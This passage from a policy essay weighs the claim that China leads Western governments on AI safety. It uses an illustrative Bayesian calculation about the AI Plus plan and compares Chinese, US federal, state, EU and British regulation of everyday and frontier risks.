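The third premise fails because leading is relative. Even if every airline cares more about profit than safety, one of them will still have the best safety record. Similarly, if the US, the UK and the EU also rank growth first in their plans, the premise would disqualify them all along with China, even though one government might be doing much more on safety than the rest.

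A critic could reply that "leading" should mean meeting some absolute standard, such as being willing to halt a dangerous model whatever the consequences. That definition makes the third premise more plausible, but the conclusion no longer contradicts the reversal claim, which is only that China emphasizes safety more than Western governments do. China could do so and still fall short of the absolute standard.

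A better reply is that the EU's growth plan rests on a binding law for frontier models and China's does not. That is a good reason to doubt that China leads Europe, but it depends on the AI Act and the gaps in the Chinese rules, and would hold even if the State Council had never issued AI Plus.

### How far AI Plus should change anyone's mind

AI Plus can still be evidence against the reversal claim without disproving it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely China would be to adopt such a plan if it did not lead on safety than if it did.

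Suppose that a government that leads on safety would issue a plan like AI Plus with probability 0.8, and that a government that does not lead would issue one with probability 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose also that someone starts with even odds on whether China leads. Imagine 200 cases, half of each kind. Among the 100 leaders, 80 issue a growth plan, and among the 100 others, 95 do. That makes 175 plans, of which 80 come from leaders:

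80 ÷ 175 ≈ 0.46

Learning about AI Plus should therefore lower this person's confidence from 50 percent to about 46 percent. If their confidence had started at 70 percent, it would fall only to about 66 percent.

The result depends mostly on the first number. A critic who thinks a real leader would issue such a plan only 40 percent of the time would end at about 30 percent, a substantial change. But the Western plans suggest that 40 percent is too low, because governments with serious safety programmes evidently issue growth plans too. Britain published its plan little more than a year after hosting the safety summit, and the EU published its own when the AI Act was already partly in force.

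### Evidence that would tell more

An action is useful evidence if a leader would take it much more often than a laggard. Suppose regulators stop a commercially important model because it failed a test for dangerous abilities. The probabilities below are again only illustrative and cover what might happen within a few years.

| What happens | Probability if China leads | Probability if it does not | Even odds become |
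|---|---|---|---|
| The government issues a growth-first plan | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46 percent |
| Regulators stop a major model over dangerous abilities | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91 percent |
| Regulators stop no such model | 0.70 | 0.97 | 42 percent |

A single case of this kind would be many times stronger evidence than AI Plus. China has no known case so far, but on these numbers this is weak evidence, since even a leader would usually have none. There may have been no model dangerous enough to stop, or officials may have settled the matter privately.

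Decisions that forced officials to choose show their priorities more clearly than plans in which they could promise everything. When Trump rejected the 90-day draft, and when China softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, each government gave up some protection to avoid slowing its companies. The Chinese rules remained binding, whereas the American framework was voluntary from the start.

To tell a leader from a laggard, it would also help to know whether regulators set a pass mark for biological or cyber risks and apply it before release, how many qualified testers they employ, and whether those testers can examine models that developers use only internally. Fines and forced delays would also count, especially against a company that the government favours. Researchers would need the same facts for each Western government, because China's refusal to approve one model would prove little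 if the EU had refused five.

### Which West, and which kind of safety

Western authorities disagree with each other, even within one country. Caixin Global describes the United States as a dual system in which the federal government promotes innovation and the states regulate risks. Whether Western authorities put development before safety also depends on the kind of safety.

China has a strong case that it does more than the US federal government to prevent everyday harms from AI. It requires approval for public chatbots and forbids companies to offer virtual partners to minors, and the federal government has no comparable system. Some of China's additional regulation is political censorship, which the United States also practices in a much milder form. The White House told the federal standards agency to delete misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks, and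 wants the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "ideological bias". That condition affects companies that sell to the government, whereas the Chinese content rules apply to nearly every public chatbot.

China and the United States are much closer on catastrophic risks. Chinese official documents discuss loss of control more fully than the American plan does, but China's filing tests have no category for it. The US government has a classified process for testing cyber abilities, but it is voluntary for developers. Neither government is known to require developers to pass a test for catastrophic risks before releasing a model. China's lead is therefore mainly in its official statements, and the September accord has probably narrowed it.

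The reversal claim is weak when applied to the EU, which has binding duties aimed at the most capable models, while China has none. China does check chatbots before release and has years of practice in enforcing its rules, whereas some EU countries were slow even to appoint an enforcer. But this administrative advantage does not extend to frontier risk. Britain is harder to place because it has a respected testing institute but its growth plan contains little about legislation.

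Compared with American states, China again falls behind on frontier risk. California's law matters more than the state's size suggests, because several of the world's leading developers have their headquarters there. Many states also regulate chatbots that talk to children or offer mental health support, so China is not alone in addressing everyday harms. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but if the campaign that Trump began in December 2025 persuades courts or Congress to override these laws, China would compare much better with the United States as a whole, even if its own rules stayed the same.

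Leading American developers are more open about safety testing than most Chinese ones, though DeepSeek did commission an outside assessment. Neither the White House nor the State Council deserves credit for these company practices.
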